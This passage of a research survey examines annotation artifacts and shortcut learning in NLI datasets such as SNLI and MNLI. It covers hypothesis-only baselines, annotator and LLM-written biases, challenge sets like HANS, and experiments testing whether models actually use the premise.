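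The same caution applies to *SEA-NLI* (2026), a set of inference examples about Southeast Asian culture. It reports hypothesis-only scores of 21 to 29 percent, below the 33 percent expected from guessing, as evidence that the data is robust against simple artifacts. The scores come from two general-purpose language models with 27 billion parameters. Unless such a model has trained on a dataset's own hypotheses, it can't have learned which words go with which label there. A model can also score below 33 percent by choosing one label nearly every time. With three equally common labels, always answering "neutral" gives an F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, of 17 percent when averaged over the labels.

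MPE is the closest comparison to SNLI because its sentences come from the same collection of photo captions. Each premise is a set of four captions for one picture, and the hypothesis is a simplified fifth caption, either for that picture or for another. The instructions printed in *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) asked workers only to choose "yes", "unknown" or "no", so nobody wrote a sentence in order to make it false. Poliak and colleagues found that MPE's words are spread much more evenly across the labels. "Sitting", the most frequent of the contradiction words they list for MPE, appears with a contradiction label 51 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for "sleeping" in SNLI. This comparison doesn't depend on whether a network could learn from 10,000 examples, so it supports the writing explanation better than the zero in the table does.

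### Few writers, many examples

Another possible source of clues is the style of individual workers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied MNLI and two crowd-written multiple-choice question sets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. The shares they report for the five most productive workers add up to about 70 percent of CommonsenseQA, 53 percent of OpenBookQA and 22 percent of MNLI. One person wrote 24 percent of OpenBookQA.

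Geva and colleagues first added a code identifying the writer to each example they gave BERT. Accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on OpenBookQA, from 53.6 to 55.3 on CommonsenseQA, and from 82.9 to 84.5 on MNLI, although the CommonsenseQA gain was not statistically significant. MNLI's workers wrote one hypothesis for each label, so the code alone is little help in predicting the answer. It presumably helped the model interpret a particular person's wording.

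They then trained BERT to identify the writer from the text. It identified the top five CommonsenseQA writers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, but scored below 0.5 for MNLI's top five.

A model that has learned patterns specific to the writers in its training data should do worse on examples by other writers. Geva and colleagues split each dataset so that no writer appeared in both training and test, and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups of unseen writers, by as much as 23 points. On MNLI, it was lower for three of the five groups, by at most 4.6 points, and higher for the other two.

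To test whether some writers just produced harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved a small share of a test writer's examples into the training set. If difficulty were the only problem, this should make little difference. On the two question sets, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points after the model had seen a few of the writer's examples, but on MNLI it hardly changed. They suggest that MNLI differed because it is larger and its writers shared the work more evenly.

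Individual style therefore seems to be a minor cause of the clues in NLI data. The clues in MNLI are mostly habits its workers shared, so using different workers for the training and test sets would not remove them. The study did not include SNLI, but SNLI's larger pool of about 2,500 workers makes it less likely that a few people's quirks explain its clues.

### When language models write the hypotheses

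Gururangan and colleagues suggested that crowd workers adopted their methods to write quickly, which they have good reason to do on small paid tasks. This incentive doesn't apply to language models, so Proebsting and Poliak (2024) provide a useful test of the explanation in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the SNLI instructions, including the example about two dogs, and had each model write hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training premises.

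The models' hypotheses mostly fit their intended labels. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with the intended label on 94.3 percent of GPT-4's, 89.7 percent of Llama's and 83.7 percent of Mistral's, compared with 92.7 percent of SNLI's. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77 percent of its labels. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each dataset and tested them on new hypotheses from the same source.

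| Writer of the hypotheses | Naive Bayes | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 64 | 72 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 86 |
| Llama 2 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | 92 | 96 |

The model-written hypotheses were much easier to label without their premises than the human ones. GPT-4's labels were the most accurate, and its hypotheses contained the strongest clues. Its most common contradiction was that somebody was swimming in a pool. The phrase occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set built from its hypotheses, which is more than one in five of the set's roughly 44,500 contradictions. For the premise that two women are hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote that two women are swimming in a pool, while the SNLI worker had put them in a living room. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" in the same way.

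A classifier needed only a few words to exploit these habits. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, the longer follow-up by Proebsting and Poliak, reports that a naive Bayes classifier limited to the ten most informative words scored above 60 percent on every model-written dataset but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI. Human writers had more varied habits, as one would expect, since SNLI had many authors and each of the new datasets has, in Geva and colleagues' terms, only one.

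The models' habits also overlap with those of human writers. BERT trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88 percent on GPT-4's and 72 percent on SNLI's. The models' entailments use general words such as "person" and "activity", their neutral sentences add feelings and relationships, and their contradictions include negation. Some of the giveaway words come from the prompt, including "there" and "outdoors" for GPT-4's entailments and "couch" for Mistral's contradictions. The prompt repeated the dog example to demonstrate the output format, which may have strengthened the example's influence.

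So annotation artifacts can arise without human haste, and careful, accurate writing does not prevent them. The crowd workers and the models had the same task of writing a sentence to fit a given label, and both were shown the same examples. The experiment doesn't rule out haste as a cause in SNLI, where it may well have pushed workers towards the easiest sentences. The models are also not fully independent of human writers, because they learn from human text and may have seen SNLI itself. But Proebsting and Poliak found little overlap in wording between the model-written hypotheses and SNLI's, and their manual review of thousands of examples found different content rather than paraphrases.

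The experiment used three models from 2023 and one prompt, and small changes to a prompt can alter the output considerably. The models also answered each request separately, so they had no record of having already used the swimming pool thousands of times, whereas a person would notice the repetition. Newer models, or prompts that ask for variety, might leave weaker clues.

It is also getting harder to tell human-written data from model-written data. Proebsting and Poliak cite a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues, who estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the crowd workers on a summarising task had used a language model to do it. A researcher who pays people to write hypotheses today may be collecting a mixture of human and GPT-4 writing patterns.

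## How do models do on tests built to defeat shortcuts?

By 2019, the best systems scored above 80 percent on MNLI but close to zero on some simple sentence pairs that researchers had written to expose shortcuts. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right label on most of a dataset's examples without being a valid inference. The hypothesis-only results showed that SNLI and MNLI contain patterns that make such rules possible. An ordinary test can't show whether a model follows one, because the shortcut and real inference usually give the same answer there. A challenge set consists of test pairs on which a named shortcut gives the wrong answer.

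Suppose a researcher suspects that a model answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The researcher can test this with the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor", which uses the same words but isn't entailed. If the only answers are "entailment" and "non-entailment", a model that guesses will get about half of such pairs right, while a model that follows the shortcut will get none. A score near zero is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a score near 50 percent. The test also needs pairs for which the shortcut gives the right answer, because otherwise a model that always answered "non-entailment" would get a perfect score.

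A model can score low on a challenge set for reasons other than relying on shortcuts, such as unfamiliar words, strange phrasing or sentences that people also find hard. Much of the work in building a challenge set goes into ruling these out.

### Swapped words and added phrases

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, made 8,193 test pairs by taking premises from SNLI's training data and replacing one word. A man holding a saxophone becomes a man holding an electric guitar, which is a contradiction if both sentences describe one scene. A couple drinking wine becomes a couple drinking champagne, which is neutral. Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data, and crowd workers checked the labels. The new pairs were easier for people than SNLI's test set, with estimated human accuracy of 94.1 percent compared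 with 87.7 percent, but much harder for neural networks, as the percentages below show.

| Model | SNLI test | New test | New test, with MNLI added to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 51.9 | 65.8 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | 74.9 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 | – |

KIM is a version of ESIM with access to WordNet, a database of relations between words, and it lost only five points. The other networks had to learn from examples which words exclude each other. ESIM labelled 98.5 percent of pairs correctly when the two swapped words had appeared in at least 100 training contradictions, but 40.2 percent when they had never appeared in one. Its accuracy was 96 percent on colours and 21 percent on ordinal numbers such as "fifth" and "16th".

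About 87 percent of the new pairs are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten every system in the table. For this reason, Glockner and colleagues warn against using the set as a main test. The low scores mean the networks often failed to answer "contradiction" when the two sentences were almost identical. DAM and ESIM got over 97 percent of the synonym pairs right, which Glockner and colleagues attribute to the shared words rather than any grasp of synonymy.

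Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, read 100 MNLI pairs that the best model of its type had mislabelled and sorted them by likely cause. The largest group, 29 percent, involved word overlap. The model tended to answer "entailment" when the sentences shared many words and "neutral" when they shared few. Another 13 percent involved negation words, which pushed the model towards "contradiction". The researchers then generated large tests for these and other causes. To test word overlap, they added "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis, which lowers the overlap without changing the label. To test negation, they added "and false is not true".

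The best model's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent on MNLI's matched set to 47.2 percent when the first phrase was added and 39.5 percent when the second was. It scored 15.1 percent on pairs made by swapping in an antonym and 21.2 percent on simple comparisons of quantities, both below the 33 percent expected from guessing. A much simpler model that ignores word order scored almost 11 points lower than the best model on MNLI, but higher than it when either phrase was added.

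The added phrases are odd, but people could still handle them. On the word-overlap test, annotators' labels matched the original ones 91 percent of the time. Naik and colleagues also added "and true is true" five times to the premise, leaving the hypothesis unchanged, and the best model's accuracy fell to 48.2 percent. So some of the drop in accuracy on these tests probably came from text unlike the training data, rather than from a shortcut based on overlap or negation.

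### Three shortcuts and thirty templates

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, avoided this problem by writing new, ordinary-looking sentences. Their challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three shortcuts based on the form of the sentences.

| Shortcut | Rule | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
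| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

The rules are nested, because every grammatical unit in these sentences is also an unbroken run of words, and every such run overlaps completely with the premise. McCoy and colleagues kept the examples for each rule separate, so no overlap example has a hypothesis that is an unbroken run of the premise's words, and no subsequence example has a hypothesis that is a grammatical unit.

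HANS has ten templates for each shortcut, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One subsequence template has the premise "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" and uses the last noun and the verb as the hypothesis, which gives pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". HANS includes 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 10,000 per shortcut and 30,000 in all.

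Templates give control over the vocabulary. If the premise said that a student read a book, a model could reject "The book read the student" as absurd without looking at the premise. McCoy and colleagues therefore used nouns that could plausibly be the subject or the object of the verbs, so that a hypothesis-only model would have few clues. Some verbs also take more than one kind of object. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can't be expected to recognise this if it has only seen "believe" followed by a person, so they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each construction the example needs.

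HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear in its sentence pairs. Models trained on MNLI predict one of three labels, so McCoy and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment".

### Why the shortcuts pay off in MNLI

The overlap shortcut is a good bet on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues searched the training data for pairs to which each rule applies and counted how often it gives the right label:

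| Shortcut | Examples that support it | Examples that contradict it | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the training examples, so it favors a rule that is right nine times in ten. The 261 exceptions do little to change this. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can get these right by learning a second shortcut, that a dropped negation means contradiction, and still use the first one for everything else.

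The counts probably reflect the writing task, since deleting words from the premise is an easy way to write an entailment. A worker who needs a false or uncertain sentence has little reason to use only the premise's words. McCoy and colleagues found so few exceptions that they suspected any crowd-written NLI dataset would encourage the same shortcuts.

### Near-perfect, then near zero

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. DAM compares words without regard to their order, and ESIM reads them in sequence. SPINN builds up a sentence's meaning along its grammatical tree, which the researchers supplied. BERT was already pretrained, and they fine-tuned it by training it further on MNLI. The figures are percentages correct, and guessing on HANS would give 50.

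| Model | MNLI | Shortcut right: overlap | Shortcut right: subsequence | Shortcut right: constituent | Shortcut wrong: overlap | Shortcut wrong: subsequence | Shortcut wrong: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models answered "entailment" almost every time. BERT did best, but its accuracy varied by sentence type. It recognised 39 percent of the time that sentences like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" don't entail "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0 percent when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". It recognised about half the time that a clause introduced by "if" or "unless" need not be true, but it never recognised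 that the main clause of such a sentence need not be true either.

HANS is not easy for people. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the 95 participants who passed some simple check questions scored 76 percent, and another 105 failed the checks. Workers in the same marketplace had scored 92 percent on MNLI in another study. Three linguists who didn't know the project scored 97 percent on HANS. Some templates produce sentences that are easy to misread, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", which at first seems to say that the actors presented the doctors.

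Human participants, though, did about equally well on both halves of the test, scoring 75 percent when the answer was "entailment" and 77 percent when it was "non-entailment". If difficult sentences were the only problem, the models' scores would have dropped on both halves, so their lopsided results are good evidence that they relied on word overlap.

### The data or the network?

A network might follow a shortcut because it can't represent anything better, or because its training data never rewarded anything better. DAM clearly has the first problem, because it doesn't use word order and so can't distinguish "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor."

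For the other models, McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the data. BERT had done well in earlier tests of whether a verb agrees with its subject, which requires telling subjects from other nouns. It still scored zero on the swaps, so it probably had the grammatical information but had not learned from MNLI that this information matters for inference. SPINN's small advantage on two of the shortcuts is a reason not to blame only the data. It trained on the same data as DAM and ESIM, so MNLI must contain some evidence against the shortcuts that a network with the right structure can use. This argument is weak, since SPINN also answered "entailment" less often when that was correct.

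McCoy and colleagues retrained the models after adding 30,000 examples to MNLI's training data, an increase of about 8 percent. The new examples came from the HANS templates but repeated no sentence pair from the test. BERT and ESIM then scored 100 percent on every group of pairs where a shortcut fails, and SPINN scored 90 percent or more. DAM still reached only 26 percent on the overlap pairs, as expected. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in NLI data and models, describes a general method of this kind, in which a model is trained on part of a challenge set to see whether it lacked examples or is unable to learn the skill.

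The retrained networks could have memorised the templates instead of learning grammar. To check, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment five times and left out six of the thirty templates each time. BERT then scored 100 percent on subject-object swaps it had never trained on, and 84 percent on sentences beginning with words like "probably", up from 8 percent. But it failed on passives. One template has a valid inference from a passive sentence ("The authors were supported by the tourists", so the tourists supported the authors) and another has an invalid one (so the authors supported the tourists). When either template was missing from training, BERT scored 0 percent on it, apparently because it gave every passive the label of the template it had seen.

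Results on an outside test were similarly mixed. The test uses pairs of sentences that compare people and animals, with the same words in both sentences. Extra training raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 28 to 73 percent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones.

### One hundred copies of BERT

These HANS results came from one trained copy of each model. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every copy began with the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples. The copies differed only in the order of those examples and in the random starting weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

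All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MNLI's matched development set. On average, two copies gave a pair the same label 93.1 percent of the time. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on another 526, some of which have doubtful gold labels. But the same copies scored anywhere from 5 to 55 percent on the HANS pairs where the overlap shortcut fails.

| Test | Example | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
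|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | – | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 9 | 67 | 33 |
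| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The earlier finding that BERT scores 0 percent on subject-object swaps was therefore partly due to chance, since the average copy scores 19 percent. The broader result holds up, because no copy did well on passives and, where the shortcut fails, none scored above 14 percent on the subsequence pairs or 24 percent on the constituent pairs.

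The MNLI score could miss such differences because very few MNLI pairs contradict the shortcut. In the training data, 0.6 percent of pairs have a hypothesis that uses only words from the premise, and less than 0.07 percent of all pairs contradict the shortcut. If the development set has the same mix, it contains six or seven pairs on which the shortcut fails. The scores of a copy that always follows the shortcut and a copy that never does would then differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, much less than the 1.2-point spread among the 100 copies.

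Two copies of a model can both score 84 percent on MNLI even if one can usually tell who visited whom and the other never can. The training examples hardly distinguish between these two solutions either, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that small random differences in training push each copy towards one or the other. They propose using either networks with stronger built-in preferences or training data that covers more kinds of sentence.

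The strict overlap rule that HANS tests applies to too few MNLI pairs to account for most of the 84 percent score. Naik and colleagues' sample of errors suggests that a looser tendency to label similar sentences as entailments may matter more, but HANS doesn't measure how much.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the difference inside the networks. They took the ten copies with the best scores on the overlap pairs and the ten with the worst, then joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another and measured the hybrid's accuracy on MNLI. Hybrids of two copies from the same group lost almost no accuracy, wherever the copies were joined. Hybrids of copies from different groups also lost little when joined near the start of the network, but they lost considerable accuracy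 when more than three quarters of the layers came from the first copy. The copies seem to share most of their processing and to diverge only in the last layers. MNLI data was enough to detect this difference, although the copies' own MNLI accuracy had not shown it.

### Large language models on HANS

Researchers still use HANS, often with the same small model, BERT. *UNMASK* (2026), which proposes a method for finding shortcuts, reports that BERT with ordinary training scores 84.6 percent on MNLI, 52.4 percent on HANS and 9.5 percent on the overlap pairs where the shortcut fails. Others test larger models. For example, *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses HANS to check the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 for shortcuts after fine-tuning it on MNLI.

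Large language models can also do the task from a written instruction, without fine-tuning. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, this way on MNLI and HANS pairs, and cites earlier results for GPT-3.5. The shortcut works on half of the HANS pairs, so a model's overall score sets a minimum for its score on the other half. For example, a model that scores 82 percent overall must score at least 64 percent on the pairs where the shortcut fails, because it can score at most 100 percent on the rest.

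| | MNLI | HANS | Minimum on HANS pairs where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI (average of ten runs) | 84 | 52 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction only | 89 | 75 | 50 |
| GPT-4o, instruction only | 91 | 82 | 64 |
| Mechanical Turk participants | 92 | 76 | 52 |
| Linguists | – | 97 | 94 |

GPT-4o clearly doesn't follow the overlap shortcut the way BERT did. It scored 82 percent on HANS, above the crowd participants and well below the linguists. HANS has been public since 2019, so GPT-4o may have seen some of it in training, which would make the score too high. The result is from 2024, and newer models, which are stronger on most language tasks, may well score higher.

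A higher HANS score doesn't always mean better inference. When Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning along with the text, its HANS score rose from 82 to 87 percent, but its MNLI score fell from 91 to 75. The diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording, and GPT-4o answered "non-entailment" more often. Answering that way helps on HANS, where many wrong answers are mistaken entailments, and hurts on MNLI.

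Large models that work from instructions don't always beat smaller fine-tuned ones on the standard datasets. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, scored 87.9 percent on SNLI and 82.6 percent on MNLI, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large scored 93.1 and 90.6 percent. Part of the gap may come from what models learn in fine-tuning besides inference, including the workers' wording habits and SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe one scene.

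Aluguvelly also ran a test similar to Naik and colleagues', adding a slang filler such as "no cap" or "tbh" to the end of each hypothesis. On SNLI, ELECTRA-small, a small fine-tuned model, lost 8.9 points, RoBERTa-large lost 3.4 and GPT-4o-mini lost 1.6. ELECTRA-small's errors tended towards "contradiction", as if the filler were evidence against the premise. The loss disappeared once its training data included some examples with fillers. Aluguvelly suggests that RoBERTa lost less because it was pretrained on more informal writing, which would also fit GPT-4o-mini's result.

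### Answering from memory

Large language models can also bring shortcuts of their own. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA-65B from Meta, GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and PaLM-540B from Google. Each model was given four worked examples and then judged whether one short statement entails another. Most of the tests used Levy/Holt, a dataset whose paired statements mention the same two things and differ only in how they relate them.

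McKenna and colleagues first asked each model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the relation in the premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. Almost none of the altered premises entail their hypotheses, so a model that reads the premise should rarely answer "entailment". LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to give that answer when they had called the hypothesis true. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias, meaning that a model accepts a hypothesis because its training text supports it, regardless of the premise.

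Names seem to trigger the memory. When the researchers replaced the people and places in both statements with other common names, the right answers stayed the same, but the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 accepted fell from 92 to 55 percent. Removing the names also strengthened a second bias, in which the models tended to answer "entailment" when the premise's verb phrase was rarer in ordinary text than the hypothesis's. This often gives the right answer because specific words are rarer than general ones and can entail them, as sprinting entails running, but a rarer phrase does not necessarily entail a more common one.

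McKenna and colleagues split the original pairs by whether memory points to the right or wrong label, to see how much memory affected accuracy. RTE-1 in the table is the first textual entailment challenge, from 2005. A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 100 means perfect.

| Model | Levy/Holt, memory right | Levy/Holt, memory wrong | RTE-1, memory right | RTE-1, memory wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
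| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |

Two of the three models did little better than guessing on Levy/Holt when what they had memorized suggested the wrong answer. Performance fell less on RTE-1, and PaLM's barely fell there, so the bias depends a good deal on the model and the test. Telling the models to ignore what they knew made little difference. All three models are old by current standards, though McKenna and colleagues saw the same kind of error in GPT-4.

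Like a hypothesis-only clue, this bias lets a model answer without using the premise. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the bias comes from facts the model absorbed in pretraining, while the clue comes from quirks in an NLI dataset. Better-written hypotheses would remove the quirks but not the memorized facts. HANS can't detect the bias because its sentences are about unnamed doctors, lawyers and senators, and no training text could settle whether "the doctor" visited "the lawyer".

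## Does a clue in the data prove that models relied on it?

The hypothesis-only results prove that a program can get many SNLI and MNLI labels right without the premise, but not that the leading models did so. Those models were given both sentences and were trained separately from the hypothesis-only classifiers. Later experiments tested the leading kind of model directly, and most found that it used both the premise and the clues.

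In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues wrote that a system can do well on these datasets "without modeling natural language inference". That follows from their baseline, but their claim that the leading models relied heavily on the clues does not. *HypoNLI* (2020) also inferred such reliance from the gap between Easy and Hard scores, arguing that models had fitted the patterns in the training hypotheses. The stronger claim that the tests never measured inference at all would require clues alone to explain the models' scores.

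### What clues alone would score

The Hard subset contains only fastText's errors, so a model that used only fastText's clues, and weighed them in the same way, would score 0 percent on it. The three models that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 69 to 73 percent on SNLI's Hard subset, so most of their right answers there came from another source, which could be the premise or clues in the hypothesis that fastText missed.

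Missed clues can't account for all of DAM's score on Hard. Hypothesis-only RoBERTa, a much stronger classifier, scored 71.8 percent on SNLI. To match DAM's 69.4 percent on Hard with that total, it would have had to miss more than a quarter of the Easy examples, which a program that counts words gets right. DAM also got 92.4 percent of Easy right, for a total of 84.7 percent. Unless the hypotheses contain many clues that RoBERTa also missed, DAM got a good part of its Hard score from the premise.

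The difference between a model's accuracy and the baseline's also hides some of what the model adds. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examine tests in which an AI system must find the mistake in a log of another system's work, and they break this difference into two parts:

accuracy of model − accuracy of baseline = gains − losses

Gains are the share of all examples that the model gets right and the baseline gets wrong, and losses are the reverse. On SNLI, DAM's gains over the fastText baseline are 0.33 × 69.4 = 22.9 points and its losses are 0.67 × 7.6 = 5.1 points. The difference of 17.8 points matches DAM's 17.7-point lead within rounding. The lead therefore understates the share of examples that DAM got right and fastText got wrong.

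*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) replaced every SNLI premise with "Something is happening." RoBERTa then scored 23.3 points higher on Easy than on Hard, and below chance on Hard. This shows that RoBERTa had learned the clues and used them when the premise was useless. The paper also takes the gap as a measure of how often a model bases its predictions on the hypothesis alone. But with real premises, RoBERTa scored 84.7 percent on Hard in Nie and colleagues' 2019 tests, which it couldn't have done by guessing from the hypothesis in the same way.

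Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, make the same point with a thought experiment. A person who learns a task from examples that happen to make cheating possible has to cheat when half of each question is hidden, but may still do the task properly when shown the whole question.

### Rewriting the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger tested this by rewriting the premise and keeping the hypothesis, with its clues, the same. They started from SNLI test examples that either a RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis or a fastText model given both sentences had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain clues. They drew 50 examples for each of the six possible label changes, and one of the two researchers rewrote each premise by hand to make the new label correct.

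One original premise describes a little girl in a pink hat walking an ox in a lush green field. It contradicts the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The rewritten premise entails the same hypothesis because the girl now sits on an ox that is carrying her through the middle of the Sahara.

Another 300 examples came from a related task, defeasible inference, in which a third sentence makes an uncertain hypothesis more or less likely. In one example, an audience listens to a concert in the dark, and the hypothesis is that the concert is at night. A third sentence saying that blackout curtains cover the windows weakens the hypothesis. When the researchers changed the hypothesis to a daytime concert, the same sentence strengthened it. A model that sees only the third sentence scores 65 percent on this dataset, where guessing would give about 50.

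The second researcher labelled every edited example without seeing the old label or the intended one. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78 for the SNLI examples and 0.76 for the others. With three equally common labels, a kappa of 0.78 means the two researchers agreed on about 85 percent of the examples, so a model cannot realistically be expected to score 100 percent.

RoBERTa had trained on the ordinary SNLI data, with both sentences. The figures are the percentages of edited SNLI examples that it labelled correctly.

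| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero. RoBERTa averaged 73 percent, down from 91 percent on the unedited test set. On the defeasible examples, it scored 75 and 76 percent for the two directions, down from 82 percent before editing. These figures are the best of five training runs, so a typical run probably did somewhat worse.

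Srikanth and Rudinger describe RoBERTa's accuracy as consistently above 70 percent, but it was 42 percent when an edited premise turned a neutral example into an entailment. RoBERTa mostly kept answering "neutral". Writers often made neutral hypotheses by adding a detail or a purpose, and RoBERTa may have learned to treat such sentences as neutral even when the premise confirms the detail. Alternatively, the edited premises in this group may require harder inferences. With 50 examples, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the gap is large enough to show that this group was harder, but it doesn't explain why.

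Rewriting a premise could introduce new giveaway words, so the researchers also tested fastText on the edited examples, giving it both sentences. It scored 16 percent on the SNLI examples and 24.3 percent on the defeasible ones, well below guessing, so individual words and phrases did not reveal the new labels. RoBERTa could not have learned the editor's habits either, because none of the edited examples were in its training data. FastText's scores were low partly because the researchers had chosen many of the examples on the basis that it got the originals right.

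This control can't detect the word-overlap shortcut that HANS exposes, because fastText adds up evidence from separate words and phrases and doesn't compare the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis. Rewriting a premise to make the hypothesis true will often bring the two sentences closer in wording, so a model that relied on overlap could pass many of these tests.

Srikanth and Rudinger accept that using the whole input is necessary but not sufficient for true inference. They tested one model on data derived from photo captions. Their result rules out the claim that this model ignored the premise, though the "but they don't" in their title is too strong for the neutral examples.

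### Swapping in a random premise

Hand-editing limits how many examples and models a researcher can test. Elazar and colleagues automate the editing in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They replace the premise with one drawn at random from the same dataset, which almost always makes "neutral" the right label because the sentences are unrelated. They then count how often a model changes its answer on examples it first labelled entailment or contradiction, which a model that ignored the premise would never do.

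The method doesn't work on SNLI, where Elazar and colleagues found that only 70 percent of 50 random pairs were neutral. Both sentences often mention a man, a woman or a boy, and because SNLI assumes that they describe the same photograph, many such pairs are contradictions. On MNLI and two other inference datasets, all 50 checked pairs were neutral.

The table gives some of the results as percentages. RTE is a small, early textual entailment dataset. WANLI is newer and has the same three labels as MNLI, but its hypotheses contain much weaker clues. The best hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline by 7 points on WANLI and by 26 on MNLI.

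| Model | Accuracy on MNLI | Answers changed, MNLI | Answers changed, WANLI | Answers changed, RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 86.8 | 73.4 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.3 | 68.6 | 99.4 | 100 |
| T5-large | 89.3 | 71.5 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Flan-T5-base | 86.1 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.9 |

Models trained on WANLI and RTE nearly always changed their answer when given the new premise. The same kinds of model trained on MNLI, including DeBERTa-large, the most accurate in the table, kept their answer about a fifth to a third of the time. One model with an MNLI accuracy of only 60.9 percent kept its answer more than half the time.

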